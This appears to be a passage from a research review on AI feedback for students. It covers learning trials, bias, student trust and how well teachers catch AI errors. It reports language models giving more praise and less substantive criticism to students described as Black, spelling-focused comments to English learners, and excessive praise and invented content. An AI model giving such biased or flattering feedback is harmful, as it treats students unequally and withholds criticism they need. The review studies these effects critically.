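Nearly all of this research concerns university students. The main exception is *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which reports two randomised trials at a high school in southwest China, with 387 students in the final analysis. Each trial lasted five weeks and used the school's own final exam to measure learning. The school banned smart devices in classrooms, so students wrote on paper, staff scanned the sheets, and students received the AI's comments as printouts.

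In the first trial, students had to report the physics homework problems they got wrong. Two groups received these problems again two and seven days later. One group had AI hints, which explained the relevant ideas without giving formulas or numbers, and a separate booklet of the workbook's answers to use as a last resort. The other had only the workbook's answers. A third group received nothing extra.

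In the second trial, two groups of students asked for AI help when they wanted it. One group chose between hints, explanations of a concept and more practice problems. The other only marked the problems they found hard, and an algorithm chose the help. A third group had no AI help.

Neither trial found a significant effect on exam scores for students as a whole. The table shows the effect compared with the group that got nothing extra, broken down by students' results in the previous exam. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

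| Help | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1: AI hints and workbook answers | 0.67* | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Trial 1: workbook answers only | 0.74 | −0.54* | −0.04 |
| Trial 2: student chose the help | −0.20 | −0.03 | 0.38* |
| Trial 2: algorithm chose the help | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that weaker students benefit from AI help that the school builds into the routine, while stronger students benefit from help they control themselves. This is plausible because a student has to understand a topic fairly well to know what to ask. In the second trial, fewer than half of the students with access used the system at all.

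The table supports a more cautious reading. In the first trial, the weakest students did at least as well with only the workbook's answers (0.74) as with AI hints (0.67). The larger figure narrowly misses statistical significance because it is less precise. Returning to their mistakes twice in a week may have been what helped these students, and that doesn't require AI. The best evidence for the hints comes from the middle third of students. In that group, students with only the workbook's answers did worse than students with nothing extra, while those with AI hints did not.

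The subgroups were also very small. The lowest third in the first trial had 39 students, only 10 of them in the comparison group. Three of the table's 12 effects are significant, and chance alone would usually produce none or one, so at least some of the effects are probably real. But in groups this small, an effect has to look large to reach significance, so the true effects are probably smaller than the ones in the table. The analysis also left out many students who lacked test scores or questionnaires, including 107 of the 373 in the second trial.

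Some students reported becoming less independent. In the first trial, the strongest students reported managing their own learning less well afterwards, and the drop was bigger with the workbook's answers (−0.97) than with AI hints (−0.48). In the second, the weakest students who chose their own help reported less autonomy (−0.38). These results give some support to Van der Kleij's worry about dependence on other people's feedback, but the worry applies to printed answers as well as to AI.

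All of these students had their usual physics teacher, and no group received extra comments from a teacher. The trials measure what AI help adds to ordinary lessons and can't show whether it could replace a teacher's feedback.

### What happens when the help stops

Better revisions can also hide a growing reliance on the tool. Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, followed students in an online web-development course over three periods in 2025 and 2026, with a different OpenAI model in each. Every student saw the automatic test results for their code, and some also got an AI hint after a wrong submission.

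In the first period, students who received a hint were more likely to get their next submission right than those who received only test results. This advantage was less consistent in the two later periods, and hints made no clear difference in any period to whether students eventually solved the exercise. Each additional 205 characters or so in a hint was associated with about half the odds that the next submission was right. Long messages may be hard to use, but harder mistakes may also need longer messages.

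The researchers then compared students on final project steps that offered no AI hints. Students who had received hints earlier in that part of the course solved 95.6% of these steps, compared with 98.1% for students who had received none. Students get hints when they make mistakes, so this small gap may reflect existing differences between the groups rather than a loss of independence. On project steps that they had started before ever seeing a hint, the students who later received hints already needed more attempts than the others. The course assigned hints at random only for some of the first period, and students later opted in, so Mihaylova and colleagues do not claim that hints caused any of these differences.

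A trial by Bastani and others, which Dai and colleagues describe, provides stronger evidence of harm. About 1,000 high-school students practised with one of two GPT-4 tutors or without AI. Both tutors improved students' work during practice. On later exams without AI, students who had used the ordinary tutor did worse, while safeguards meant to protect learning in the other tutor largely prevented this harm. Feedback on a finished answer differs from a chatbot that helps with every step, but it can have a similar effect if it supplies the answer.

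None of these trials compared AI feedback with a teacher's in a school and then tested pupils again after a gap. The physics exams came at the end of the five weeks, so they don't show what students retained afterwards. Mihaylova and colleagues cite a study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17 that included a test a week later. It found no significant difference in the correctness of their work, but the tool wrote code for them instead of commenting on theirs.

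### What a decisive trial would measure

To settle the question, a trial would need at least four groups of pupils doing the same work. One group would get comments from their teacher, one would get AI feedback directly, one would get AI feedback that the teacher had reviewed, and one would get only time to reread and revise. Without the last group, equal results for AI and teacher feedback could mean either that both helped or that neither did.

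A trial should deliver each kind of feedback when it would normally arrive, with AI comments coming within seconds and a teacher's after the usual number of days. The researchers should also record how many minutes teachers spend on feedback, because a trial that gives them 30 minutes for each piece of work, as in Zurich, compares AI with a service that few schools can offer.

The researchers should score the revised work and then, a few weeks later, set a new task that needs the same skill, for pupils to do without AI. After the gas task, that might be a table of liquids. After a search on energy drinks, it might be a search on sleeping pills, with pupils noting their sources. After a role-play, it should be a conversation with someone the pupil hasn't met. People who don't know which group a pupil was in should mark all the work, on a scale that leaves room above the average score.

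Before the trial, the researchers should also state how large a difference would matter. Kluger and DeNisi's average effect for feedback was about 0.4 standard deviations, so if AI feedback were 0.2 worse than a teacher's, pupils might lose half the benefit of feedback. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes many pupils, because with 30 in each group the confidence interval extends about 0.5 either side of the estimate, before any adjustment for earlier scores. With 300 in each group, it extends about 0.16. Randomising whole classes, or checking whether weak and strong pupils respond differently, would take considerably more pupils.

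Most science classes write another explanation within a month. A trial could collect these explanations, with the names removed, and use them as the later task, which would add little work for the teacher.

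## Whether feedback is fair and whether students trust it

A trial can show that AI feedback works on average without revealing that some pupils get worse comments than others. To test for this, researchers give a model the same piece of work several times and change only the description of the pupil.

### The same essay from different students

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) tested whether AI feedback changes with what the model is told about the student. It used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, half on whether a school should require community service and half on whether a landform on Mars is natural. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two of Meta's Llama models commented on every essay 13 times, once with no information about the student and 12 times with an added sentence such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is female." The Hechinger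 Report covered the study in a 2026 article, "AI gives more praise, less criticism to Black students".

The comments changed with the description of the student. Those for Black students praised personal experience and often called the writing powerful. Those for Hispanic students corrected their English, much as the comments for English learners did, although the prompt included nothing about language. White students got more advice on evidence and argument structure. Students who "do not meet academic standards" got short spelling corrections, while high achievers got suggestions for developing their ideas.

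To measure the shift, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 words that most distinguished the comments for each description, leaving out common words and words about the essay topics. The list for students described as Black included "great", "powerful" and "experience", and the list for those described as English learners included "spelling", "verb" and "mistake". The table shows what share of the counted words came from each list.

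| Description | Share with no description | Share with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Below academic standards | 10.6% | 13.0% |

The researchers chose words that were typical of the comments for each description, then counted them in the same comments, so some increase was almost certain. The shares also don't measure how much praise or criticism a student got. Conclusions about that come from reading the word lists and examples. Still, the themes were similar in all four models, and one added sentence nearly tripled the share of words typical of comments to Black students.

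Few teachers would type a student's race into a prompt, but many leave the name on the essay. When Tan and colleagues gave the models only names, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Software connected to a school's records may pose the larger risk, because it could add a student's test results, language status or disability to the prompt without the teacher noticing.

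The essay itself can also contain clues about gender. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, took 600 student essays that mentioned men or women and swapped the gendered words, so that a boy who dreamed of being a cowboy became a girl who dreamed of being a cowgirl. Six models (GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3 8B and two DeepSeek models) commented on both versions. The researchers converted each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between the two comments on each essay.

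Changing male words to female ones in essays shifted the comments of all six models, with small to medium effect sizes (0.26 to 0.35). The reverse change had no clear effect. The researchers also ran 300 unchanged essays a second time and found almost no difference beyond chance, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the shift.

In a second experiment, the prompt described the writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. Only three models gave John and Emily clearly different comments, with effect sizes of about 0.2 for GPT-5 mini, 0.6 for GPT-4o mini and more than 1.1 for Llama 3 8B.

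The distance between two comments measures how much they differ, not which is better. Du and colleagues also report that female students got more orders and male students more choices. For example, GPT-4o mini advised Emily to avoid overly complex sentences, while its advice to John began "You could have". But on the researchers' measure of language that leaves the student a choice, GPT-4o mini scored 28.0 for male writers, 27.1 for female writers and 25.5 for neutral ones. The gap between male and female writers is tiny, and neutral writers got the least choice. The evidence for a change in tone is stronger, since Llama 3 8B used words such as "you" and "your" nearly twice as often when the gendered words in an essay were female.

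Removing obvious labels may not help if a model reacts to subtler ones. *Racist or just biased?* (2024), an older study of scores rather than comments, found that an OpenAI model gave higher scores when the prompt included the word "Black" and lower scores when it mentioned an "inner-city school". The researchers suspected that OpenAI had guarded against bias only where a prompt names race, but could not prove it.

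### Why softer feedback can do harm

Suppose two students hand in the same letter about community service, which makes a strong claim without evidence. One is told that the claim needs an example, and the other is told that the letter is powerful and personal. The second student will probably enjoy the feedback more, but has no reason to look for evidence, in this letter or the next. Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, an American non-profit, told The Hechinger Report that she worried Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

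The opposing argument is that encouragement builds confidence, and that students engage more when teachers acknowledge their identity and experience. Both arguments can be true if the encouragement comes with a specific next step. Tan and colleagues did not test whether any student learned less, so the harm is an inference, but it fits the Japanese biology study, in which students did worse on their next attempt when the explanation included praise.

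Students can also notice when criticism is missing. In *Evaluation of Few-Shot AI-Generated Feedback on Case Reports in Physical Therapy Education* by Sudo, Noborimoto and Takahashi (2025), a physiotherapy student found the AI's praise affirming but was left wondering whether the work was good enough. A student who already expects teachers to go easy on them may feel this doubt more strongly.

A teacher who reads comments one at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern. In a comment with 100 counted words, about one word would come from the list for Black students without the description, and about three would with it. Each comment may be sensible, and the teacher never sees the comment that the same essay would have received if another student had written it. Tan and colleagues found that their word lists became stable only after about 300 essays for each description, twice as many as a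 teacher with five classes collects for one assignment.

Tan nevertheless recommends that teachers review AI comments before students see them, although this slows feedback down. Teachers could catch a condescending comment this way, but not a slight bias across a whole year group. To find that, the school or the software company has to run the same essays many times with different descriptions of the student.

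As a precaution, teachers can tell the model what help a student needs without giving the reason, so that a label such as "English learner" doesn't influence the feedback. For example, a teacher whose student is learning English can ask for short sentences and explanations of technical terms, then ask separately for comments on the argument.

### Second-language writers, dialect and human teachers

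The clearest evidence on second-language writers comes from Tan and colleagues' study. When the writer was described as an English learner, the feedback used more words about grammar and spelling, and used "evidence", "argument", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less often. Some learners do want help with their English, but the essays, including their language mistakes, were the same as in the other conditions. A student with a weak argument and a few spelling mistakes would get feedback mainly on the spelling.

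This experiment tests how a model responds to the label. A real second-language essay contains different mistakes, which may lead the model to change its comments even without a label. They may also lead it to misjudge the ideas, the problem Bennett described in the mathematics classroom.

The evidence on dialect is less direct. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies of the risks of language models in education, cites research showing that models associate certain names and dialects with particular traits and jobs, often in line with dominant cultural norms. Tan and colleagues cite work showing that models favour standard academic English. Both findings suggest that a model could treat a feature of African American English, for example, as a mistake or a sign of weak reasoning. A direct test would give a model the same argument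 in two dialects and compare its comments on the reasoning.

Human teachers show similar biases. According to research that Tan and colleagues summarise, teachers, especially white teachers, tend to praise minority students too much and hold back substantial criticism, partly for fear of seeming racist. Studies have also linked teachers' judgements to gender stereotypes and found that teachers expect less of English learners and students with learning disabilities. Models learn from human writing, so it isn't surprising that they reproduce these habits.

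Tan and colleagues did not ask teachers to comment on the same 600 essays, so their results don't show whether models are more or less biased than teachers. Bias is easier to measure in a model, because a teacher who had to comment on 600 essays 13 times each would remember them. Models are generally lenient, and even more so toward some groups.

### What changes when students know the source

Students' trust depends partly on who they think wrote the comment. In *AI or Human?*, Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues (2024) asked 457 university students to rate human and AI comments before and after learning which was which. Once they knew, students rated the AI comments lower and preferred the human ones more strongly. Students who had wrongly guessed the source tended to rate AI comments higher than those who had guessed correctly. The pattern was similar across academic levels, genders and subjects.

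Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback on Feedback*, studied 32 student teachers in Germany who had written about a poem and what it showed them about the German language. Half received comments from their teacher and half from Llama 3, which was given ten of the teacher's earlier comments as examples. The students were not told who or what had written their comments. The groups did not differ significantly in how helpful or motivating they found the comments, but five of the 16 students with AI comments complained that these repeated what they had written, and none of the students with teacher comments did.

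The researchers then asked all 32 students to assume that a machine had written their feedback. About 63% said they would value it less, and 44% missed the teacher's interest or appreciation. Nobody mentioned an emotional benefit. Yet students who tried to guess the source were right only 59% of the time, not much better than chance.

Thirteen students found the teacher's comments helpful and ten found the AI's helpful, but with only 16 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The task also asked students to reveal personal attitudes, so they may have cared more about who was reading than they would have for a chemistry question.

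Guesses about the source can mislead researchers too. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers rated AI-written comments slightly more useful than experts' comments, with averages of 7.52 and 7.24. Comments they believed came from AI averaged 5.87. The lower rating could reflect prejudice against AI, but the trainees may also have assumed that any poor comment came from AI.

In *Quality counts?*, Ruwe and Kuklick (2026) labelled the same prepared comments as coming from either an educator or a language model and showed them to 173 university students. Some comments gave only a verdict and a definition, while others added worked examples and references to the text. The AI label made students trust the provider less, but they preferred the better comments under either label, so quality seemed to matter more than the label.

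Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, separated students' opinions of feedback from their opinions of its source. They analysed ratings from 82 British psychology students, who each saw three comments on their own statistics answers: one by a teaching assistant, one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the teaching assistant's comment rewritten by Claude. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

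| Comment by | Useful, source hidden | Useful, source known | Genuine, source hidden | Genuine, source known | Credibility of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistant | 3.17 | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.32 | 4.18 |
| Claude | 4.12 | 4.03 | 4.11 | 3.67 | 3.28 |
| Assistant, rewritten by Claude | 4.03 | 3.99 | 3.82 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

Knowing the source made students think Claude's comments were less genuine, but hardly changed how useful they found them. They still rated Claude's comments as more useful and more genuine than the human assistant's, but they rated the assistant as a much more credible source. Students may therefore believe a mediocre comment from a person over a better one from a machine.

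These results concern ratings, not what students did with the comments. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) describes a 2009 experiment in which students believed that either an instructor or a computer had written detailed comments on their essays. The supposed source had little effect on their performance. In a follow-up, some students who thought the comments came from a computer ignored its praise because they assumed it praised everyone.

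In Vu and colleagues' own experiment, 27 programming students each had one text tutoring session with a "human" tutor and one with an "AI" tutor, but the same person played both. Students' ratings of the two did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. In interviews, students often doubted that an AI could care about them. Believing the tutor was human made some students work harder and made others afraid of asking too many questions. That fear supports using AI for first attempts that students would rather nobody saw.

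### Physics arguments and a comment bank

Students often judge AI feedback favourably when they use it in a course. Allen, Shanker and Rebello (2025), in *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores*, studied a large introductory physics class at an American university. Students explained in words how they had solved an energy problem, and GPT-4o commented using a rubric and an ideal answer. The prompt limited each comment to 100 words and told the model to leave out compliments and remarks about grammar.

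In a study by Allen and colleagues, most students found the comments mostly useful and mostly accurate. Students who had got the problem wrong rated them about the same as those who had got it right, on both a hard quiz (730 students) and an easier one (565 students). Allen and colleagues call this extremely promising, but it could also be a warning. Herklotz and colleagues found that faulty comments were most common on wrong answers, so students who got the problem wrong may have been equally satisfied because they couldn't see the faults. Allen and colleagues had not yet compared the comments with a person's. Their students also earned bonus points for filling in the survey, and did so too late in the course for the feedback to help much.

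The interviews at King's College London concern feedback that was automated but not generated by AI. *Can automation make feedback feel more human?* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes an economics course with more than 700 students and 15 graduate teaching assistants. The assistants judged the work and chose comments from a shared bank, and an Excel program assembled the comments into a document for each student.

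Students often felt that the feedback was personal because it referred to their answers and the criteria, although much of the wording was standard. They trusted it because it was specific, gave them something to do, and sounded like an economist. The markers also trusted the system because they could still use their own judgement. The interviews show that students can accept automated wording when a person has judged the work, but they do not show that students would trust a model's judgement.

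### Whether to tell students

If teachers disclose that they use AI for feedback, some students will value the comments less and may ignore them. If teachers don't disclose it, students who find out may stop trusting comments that the teacher wrote alone.

The teachers interviewed in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) differed on whether to tell students they had used AI. One always told students, who could recognise AI writing anyway. Another would tell older students but not younger ones, and thought parents who discovered AI-written messages would conclude that the school didn't care about their child. A third was willing to disclose AI use in comments based on learning outcomes but not in welcome notes and other personal remarks.

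The only student interviewed was less concerned about AI than about whether the teacher had read the work. They accepted AI wording that reflected the teacher's own reading and criteria, but rejected comments a teacher had pasted in without reading. Discovering undisclosed AI use would give them a reason to go to someone else for help. One student can't speak for the rest, but this view usefully distinguishes who wrote the sentences from who made the judgement.

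Being open with students about AI feedback may do less harm than teachers fear. In Zhang and colleagues' study, usefulness ratings fell by less than a tenth of a point. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) reports that a transparency statement changed how helpful and accurate students thought an AI grader was, but not whether they wanted to use it for homework or exams. Neither study measured whether students acted on the comments, and failing to act on them would be the more serious harm.

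Concealment is also unlikely to last. Only 32 of the 82 students in Zhang and colleagues' study correctly identified the purely AI comment, but those with more experience of using AI in their education were better at it. In Rüdian and colleagues' study, excessive praise and invented content revealed the use of AI. Vu and colleagues cite research in which people felt less supported by a message as soon as they suspected that AI was involved. A teacher who hides AI use may therefore lose credit even for the comments they wrote themselves.

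Improving the comments may also soften the effect of disclosure. Sudo and colleagues gave 35 physiotherapy students two comments on a case report, both by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote one without examples and the other after seeing nine comments by a teacher. After learning that an AI had written them, students were more likely to lower their ratings of the comment written without examples on 15 of 18 questions, and more likely to raise their ratings of the comment written with examples on all 18. More than half the students changed nothing, and the study was too small to be conclusive.

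The most common proposal for restoring credibility is to have a teacher review the comments and tell students so. The evidence that this works is encouraging but indirect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, students rated the comments that Claude had rewritten nearly as credible as the assistant's own (4.04 against 4.18) and much more credible than Claude's (3.28). But a person had written those comments before Claude polished them. In teacher-reviewed feedback, the AI usually makes the first judgement, and students may give the teacher less credit for that.

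*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) reports that university students rated comments written with AI help about as useful as those written without it. Interviewed students found the two hard to tell apart and preferred that a human oversee the feedback, and some were hesitant about feedback that came entirely from AI. The ratings cover only comments that students received and chose to rate, and the interviews don't show that oversight makes students use the comments more.

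Whatever the law requires, a teacher can tell students how they reviewed an AI-drafted comment, as well as that AI was involved. For the puddle question, a note might read: "AI drafted this comment. I read your answer first, agreed that boiling was the main problem, and changed the last question." The note has to be true, so a teacher who only glanced at the comment shouldn't send it.

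## How well teachers catch the mistakes

Telling students that a teacher has checked an AI comment is worthwhile only if teachers notice when the comment is wrong. Supporters of teacher review tend to assume they do. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by logging what reviewers do with AI drafts and by planting errors to see who spots them.

### An economics course at Michigan

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of teacher-reviewed feedback in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students, 11 teaching assistants and 1,366 essays. In one assignment, students explained what would happen if the government responded to the fashion for oat milk by supporting the price of almond milk or taxing farmers' water. They wrote a first draft and revised it after receiving comments.

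The assistants used FeedbackWriter, a program that ran on GPT-4o and checked student writing against a rubric of about 35 items. One item was whether the student had identified almond milk and oat milk as substitutes in consumption. For each item, the program highlighted the relevant sentences, marked the item as met or missing, and suggested a comment. If the item was missing, the comment was a question or hint that did not reveal the answer. A stock comment from earlier semesters appeared beside it. Assistants could reverse the verdict, insert and edit either comment, or write their own. The final comment box started empty, so students saw only what an assistant had chosen to put there.

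The researchers randomly assigned assistants and their classes to use either FeedbackWriter or the same screen without AI suggestions, then switched the groups for the second assignment. Both groups had the same rubric and stock comments.

| Average | With AI suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Score on first draft | 47% | 50% |
| Score on revised draft | 69% | 67% |
| Comments per first draft, assignment 1 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
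| Comments per first draft, assignment 2 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Words of feedback per essay | 286 | 157 |
| Score on later test | 59% | 56% |

After allowing for the quality of the first draft, Lu and colleagues estimated the advantage in revision at an effect size of 0.50, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. This was about five percentage points in marks, or roughly two more rubric items. Revisions were also better when assistants used more of the AI's comments on mistakes. But the two groups did not differ significantly on an optional quiz the day after the revised drafts were due. The researchers suspect that revising an essay once gives students too little practice with each idea.

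A weakness of the revision result is that GPT-4o scored the drafts, using the same method that had produced the suggestions. The researchers did this because the assistants' marks varied too much from person to person. Students who followed the AI's hints were therefore revising to match how the AI applied the rubric, and the same AI then gave them higher scores for doing so. The advantage disappeared on the later test, which people marked without knowing which feedback each student had received. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, the university's own account, quotes one of the researchers as saying that such systems can help students "learn more effectively". The trial found evidence of better revisions, but not of better learning.

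### What 88% agreement means

The assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's verdicts and reversed the other 11.3%. This could mean that the AI was usually right and the assistants corrected it when it wasn't, or that they deferred to it. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which, because an assistant who accepted every verdict without reading the essays would have agreed with the AI 100% of the time, however many of the verdicts were wrong.

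To find out how many mistakes the assistants missed, someone has to judge the essays independently. Lu and colleagues had an expert do this for 60 essays to check the AI scoring of drafts. The expert agreed with GPT-4o on 84.6% of 2,100 judgements.

If the expert was right, and the AI was equally accurate on the verdicts that the assistants reviewed, about 15.4 of every 100 verdicts were wrong. The assistants reversed 11.3 of every 100. Even if every reversal was correct, the assistants missed roughly four wrong verdicts in every 100, which is more than a quarter of the errors and one or two per essay on a 35-item rubric. The real number is probably higher, because some of the reversals must have been mistakes. But the expert may have read the rubric differently from the assistants, and a different expert might have produced a different figure.

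The assistants changed far more verdicts on the first assignment (4.7 per first draft) than on the second (0.7). The instructors thought the second rubric was clearer, so the AI may have made fewer mistakes on that assignment. A different group of assistants used FeedbackWriter on each assignment, so the drop doesn't show that people grew careless with practice. One group of five or six may have been more trusting than the other.

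In interviews, the assistants said they made their own judgement before looking at the AI's. They found it easy to correct the AI when it wrongly marked an item as missing, but harder to notice when it wrongly marked one as met, which is the more harmful error. One admitted that they "might skip over something" that the AI had called good.

The AI also caught mistakes that the assistants had missed. While marking the final draft, several assistants working without it realised they had overlooked an error in the first. Assistants who used the AI gave more consistent scores, but the scores alone don't show whether they applied the rubric more carefully or relied on the same suggestions.

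These teaching assistants had earned top grades in the course, spent a semester training to give feedback, and met weekly to compare their marking. The instructors had rewritten the rubric to make it clearer for the AI. Agreement can be much lower elsewhere. *When LLMs Help* (2026) reports substantial disagreement between an AI system and teaching assistants about how to grade mathematical proofs, although the assistants could still find the AI's comments on work with major errors useful.

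### What teachers send on

Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, studied records from Tutoria, a feedback platform used by teachers in Brazil. They covered 117 teachers and 1,349 AI-drafted comments on short answers in subjects such as high-school chemistry and university computer science. Some of the records came from controlled studies and others from ordinary classes. Teachers tagged each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and a model then drafted a comment that they could send, edit or rewrite.

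Teachers sent 1,050 of the drafts (77.8%) unchanged, and 57 of the 117 teachers edited none. Half of the teachers changed fewer than 6% of their drafts, while the tenth who edited most changed about two-thirds or more.

This is less alarming than it sounds, for two reasons. The teacher had judged the answer before the model wrote anything, so the model had less opportunity to get the main verdict wrong. Also, teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts on average, but a few reviewed far more, so many probably saw only a handful. A teacher who edits 22% of drafts but reviews only three has a 47% chance of editing none. Borchers and colleagues also warn that sending a draft unchanged doesn't mean the teacher agreed with it. The teacher may have been short of time or thought the draft wasn't worth fixing.

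When teachers did edit the AI's drafts, they mostly shortened them. The drafts they edited averaged 48 words, compared with 42 for the ones they left alone, and they cut them to about 41. They also simplified the comments, reducing the share that contained a full explanation or a strategy from 60% to 48%. Shorter comments are easier to use, but without the explanation students may not see why they were wrong.

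A few edits corrected the AI's judgement. One teacher replaced its congratulations with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Others changed a comment from English to Portuguese or added a warning about plagiarism.

Nobody recorded which of the 1,349 drafts contained mistakes, so the editing rate can't show how many the teachers caught. Suppose, for example, that 12 of every 100 drafts are wrong and that teachers edit 22 of every 100. If they chose drafts without regard to which were wrong, perhaps trimming the longest, they would edit only 2.6 of the wrong ones on average (12 × 0.22), and some of those would still be wrong after trimming. If they edited drafts because they had spotted mistakes, the same 22 edits could cover all 12 wrong drafts.

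Teachers notice some faults in AI feedback. In a survey of secondary teachers reported in *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), 18% said the AI's feedback on students' work was incorrect or misleading, and 24% called it vague or unhelpful. The AI sometimes used different point scales for different students or took off marks for things the task didn't ask for, and teachers often adjusted or ignored its scores. They had more confidence in its written comments, although errors in comments can be much harder to see than a score on the wrong scale.

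### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure how many mistakes reviewers miss by planting the mistakes themselves. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise, a list of which of its five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was either 8, because four answers were right, or 2, because only one was, so the suggestion was always too harsh or too lenient. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell teachers that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

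| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark if a colleague suggested it | If an AI suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggested mark was harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up further from the fair mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's distance from the fair mark. The simple difference between the averages was about 14%. When the suggested mark was lenient, who teachers thought it came from made no clear difference.

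How far the marks were from the fair one may matter more than the label. Teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the right answers, yet their marks were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points away from it. That is about half to two-thirds of the planted three-point error, even when teachers thought a colleague had made it. Goulas and colleagues interpret this as strong anchoring, the tendency for a first number to pull later judgements towards it. But no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so it's unclear how much of the gap the suggested 5 caused. Some teachers may have been generous to a student with one right answer.

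The researchers also found that teachers deferred more to harsh AI marks if they were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities, or felt confident with technology. They advise caution because some of these differences could be due to chance. If the differences are real, the teachers most eager to try AI marking may be among those least likely to correct it.

On average, the teachers didn't think the AI was more able than a colleague, but their opinion of its ability fell less when it was harsh than when it was lenient. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that when AI is strict, "people read that as competence". In Greece, teachers corrected overly strict marks less when the marks were labelled as AI-generated. This complicates Lu and colleagues' recommendation to make AI verdicts stricter, which they based on assistants finding overly strict verdicts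 easy to correct. Even so, the average distance was larger for lenient marks under both labels, which fits the assistants' experience that undeserved praise is harder to correct.

The clearest figure for how many errors people catch comes from a study of teaching videos, so it is only indirect evidence about student work. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts with teaching experience to score 12 videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5, and then showed them an AI's scores and reasons for the same videos. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which gave them 26 usable planted errors. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had changed any scores.

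The experts disagreed with the AI on 44% of the planted errors. They also disagreed with 10% of the scores that were about right. Larger errors were easier to catch:

| Size of the planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

A four-point error on a five-point scale means that the AI gave the worst possible score where it had originally given the best, or the reverse. The experts still failed to object to these errors 45% of the time. They caught undeserved praise slightly more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%), the opposite of what the Michigan assistants reported.

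The experts had an advantage because they had already watched each video and scored it themselves, whereas a teacher checking 150 AI comments at speed has formed no opinion of most of the work. Rates like these would be better than random editing. In the example of 100 drafts with 12 mistakes, a reviewer who caught 44% of the mistakes and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound drafts would question about 14 drafts. Five of those would be wrong, and the other seven mistakes would reach students.

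The AI also helped the experts. All 12 had accepted a video that placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and the AI flagged the mistake. After the experts saw the AI's unaltered scores, their scores moved closer to the reference scores, with the average error falling from 0.87 to 0.73. However, the researcher who set the reference scores had consulted the AI's comments, and the improvement was smaller when the reference came only from the experts' earlier scores. No group scored the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement may also have come from practice.

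Correcting a mistake also takes effort beyond noticing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Teachers face the same trade-off when they can send an AI comment with one click but have to rewrite it to improve it.

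No published experiment appears to have measured how often teachers catch mistakes planted in AI comments on students' work. Mistakes in comments may well be harder to catch than wrong marks. The Greek teachers could compare each mark with a list of right and wrong answers, but a teacher reading a comment has to work out what it should have said, including anything it left out. In the Munich statistics exam, for example, a reviewer would have had to remember how the variable about children was defined to notice that the model had misread it.

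Better evidence on marks may come soon. Goulas, Megalokonomou and a colleague planned a second experiment, described in AEA RCT Registry's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), in which 3,000 teachers would mark a real handwritten script with no AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. The teachers with no AI would be the missing group that marks without a suggestion. AEA RCT Registry's *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* describes an online experiment on whether teachers mark differently when the AI explains its suggested grade. Both registrations give plans but no results.

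### Whether checking uses up the time saved

In the Michigan trial, the assistants took about as long to mark with the AI as without it. Yet they described its suggestions as time-saving, and one said that giving feedback was "much quicker" with it. Lu and colleagues estimated the time from the first and last actions on each essay, so any breaks would be included in both groups' times. The mismatch is a good reason not to rely on surveys that ask teachers how much time AI saves them.

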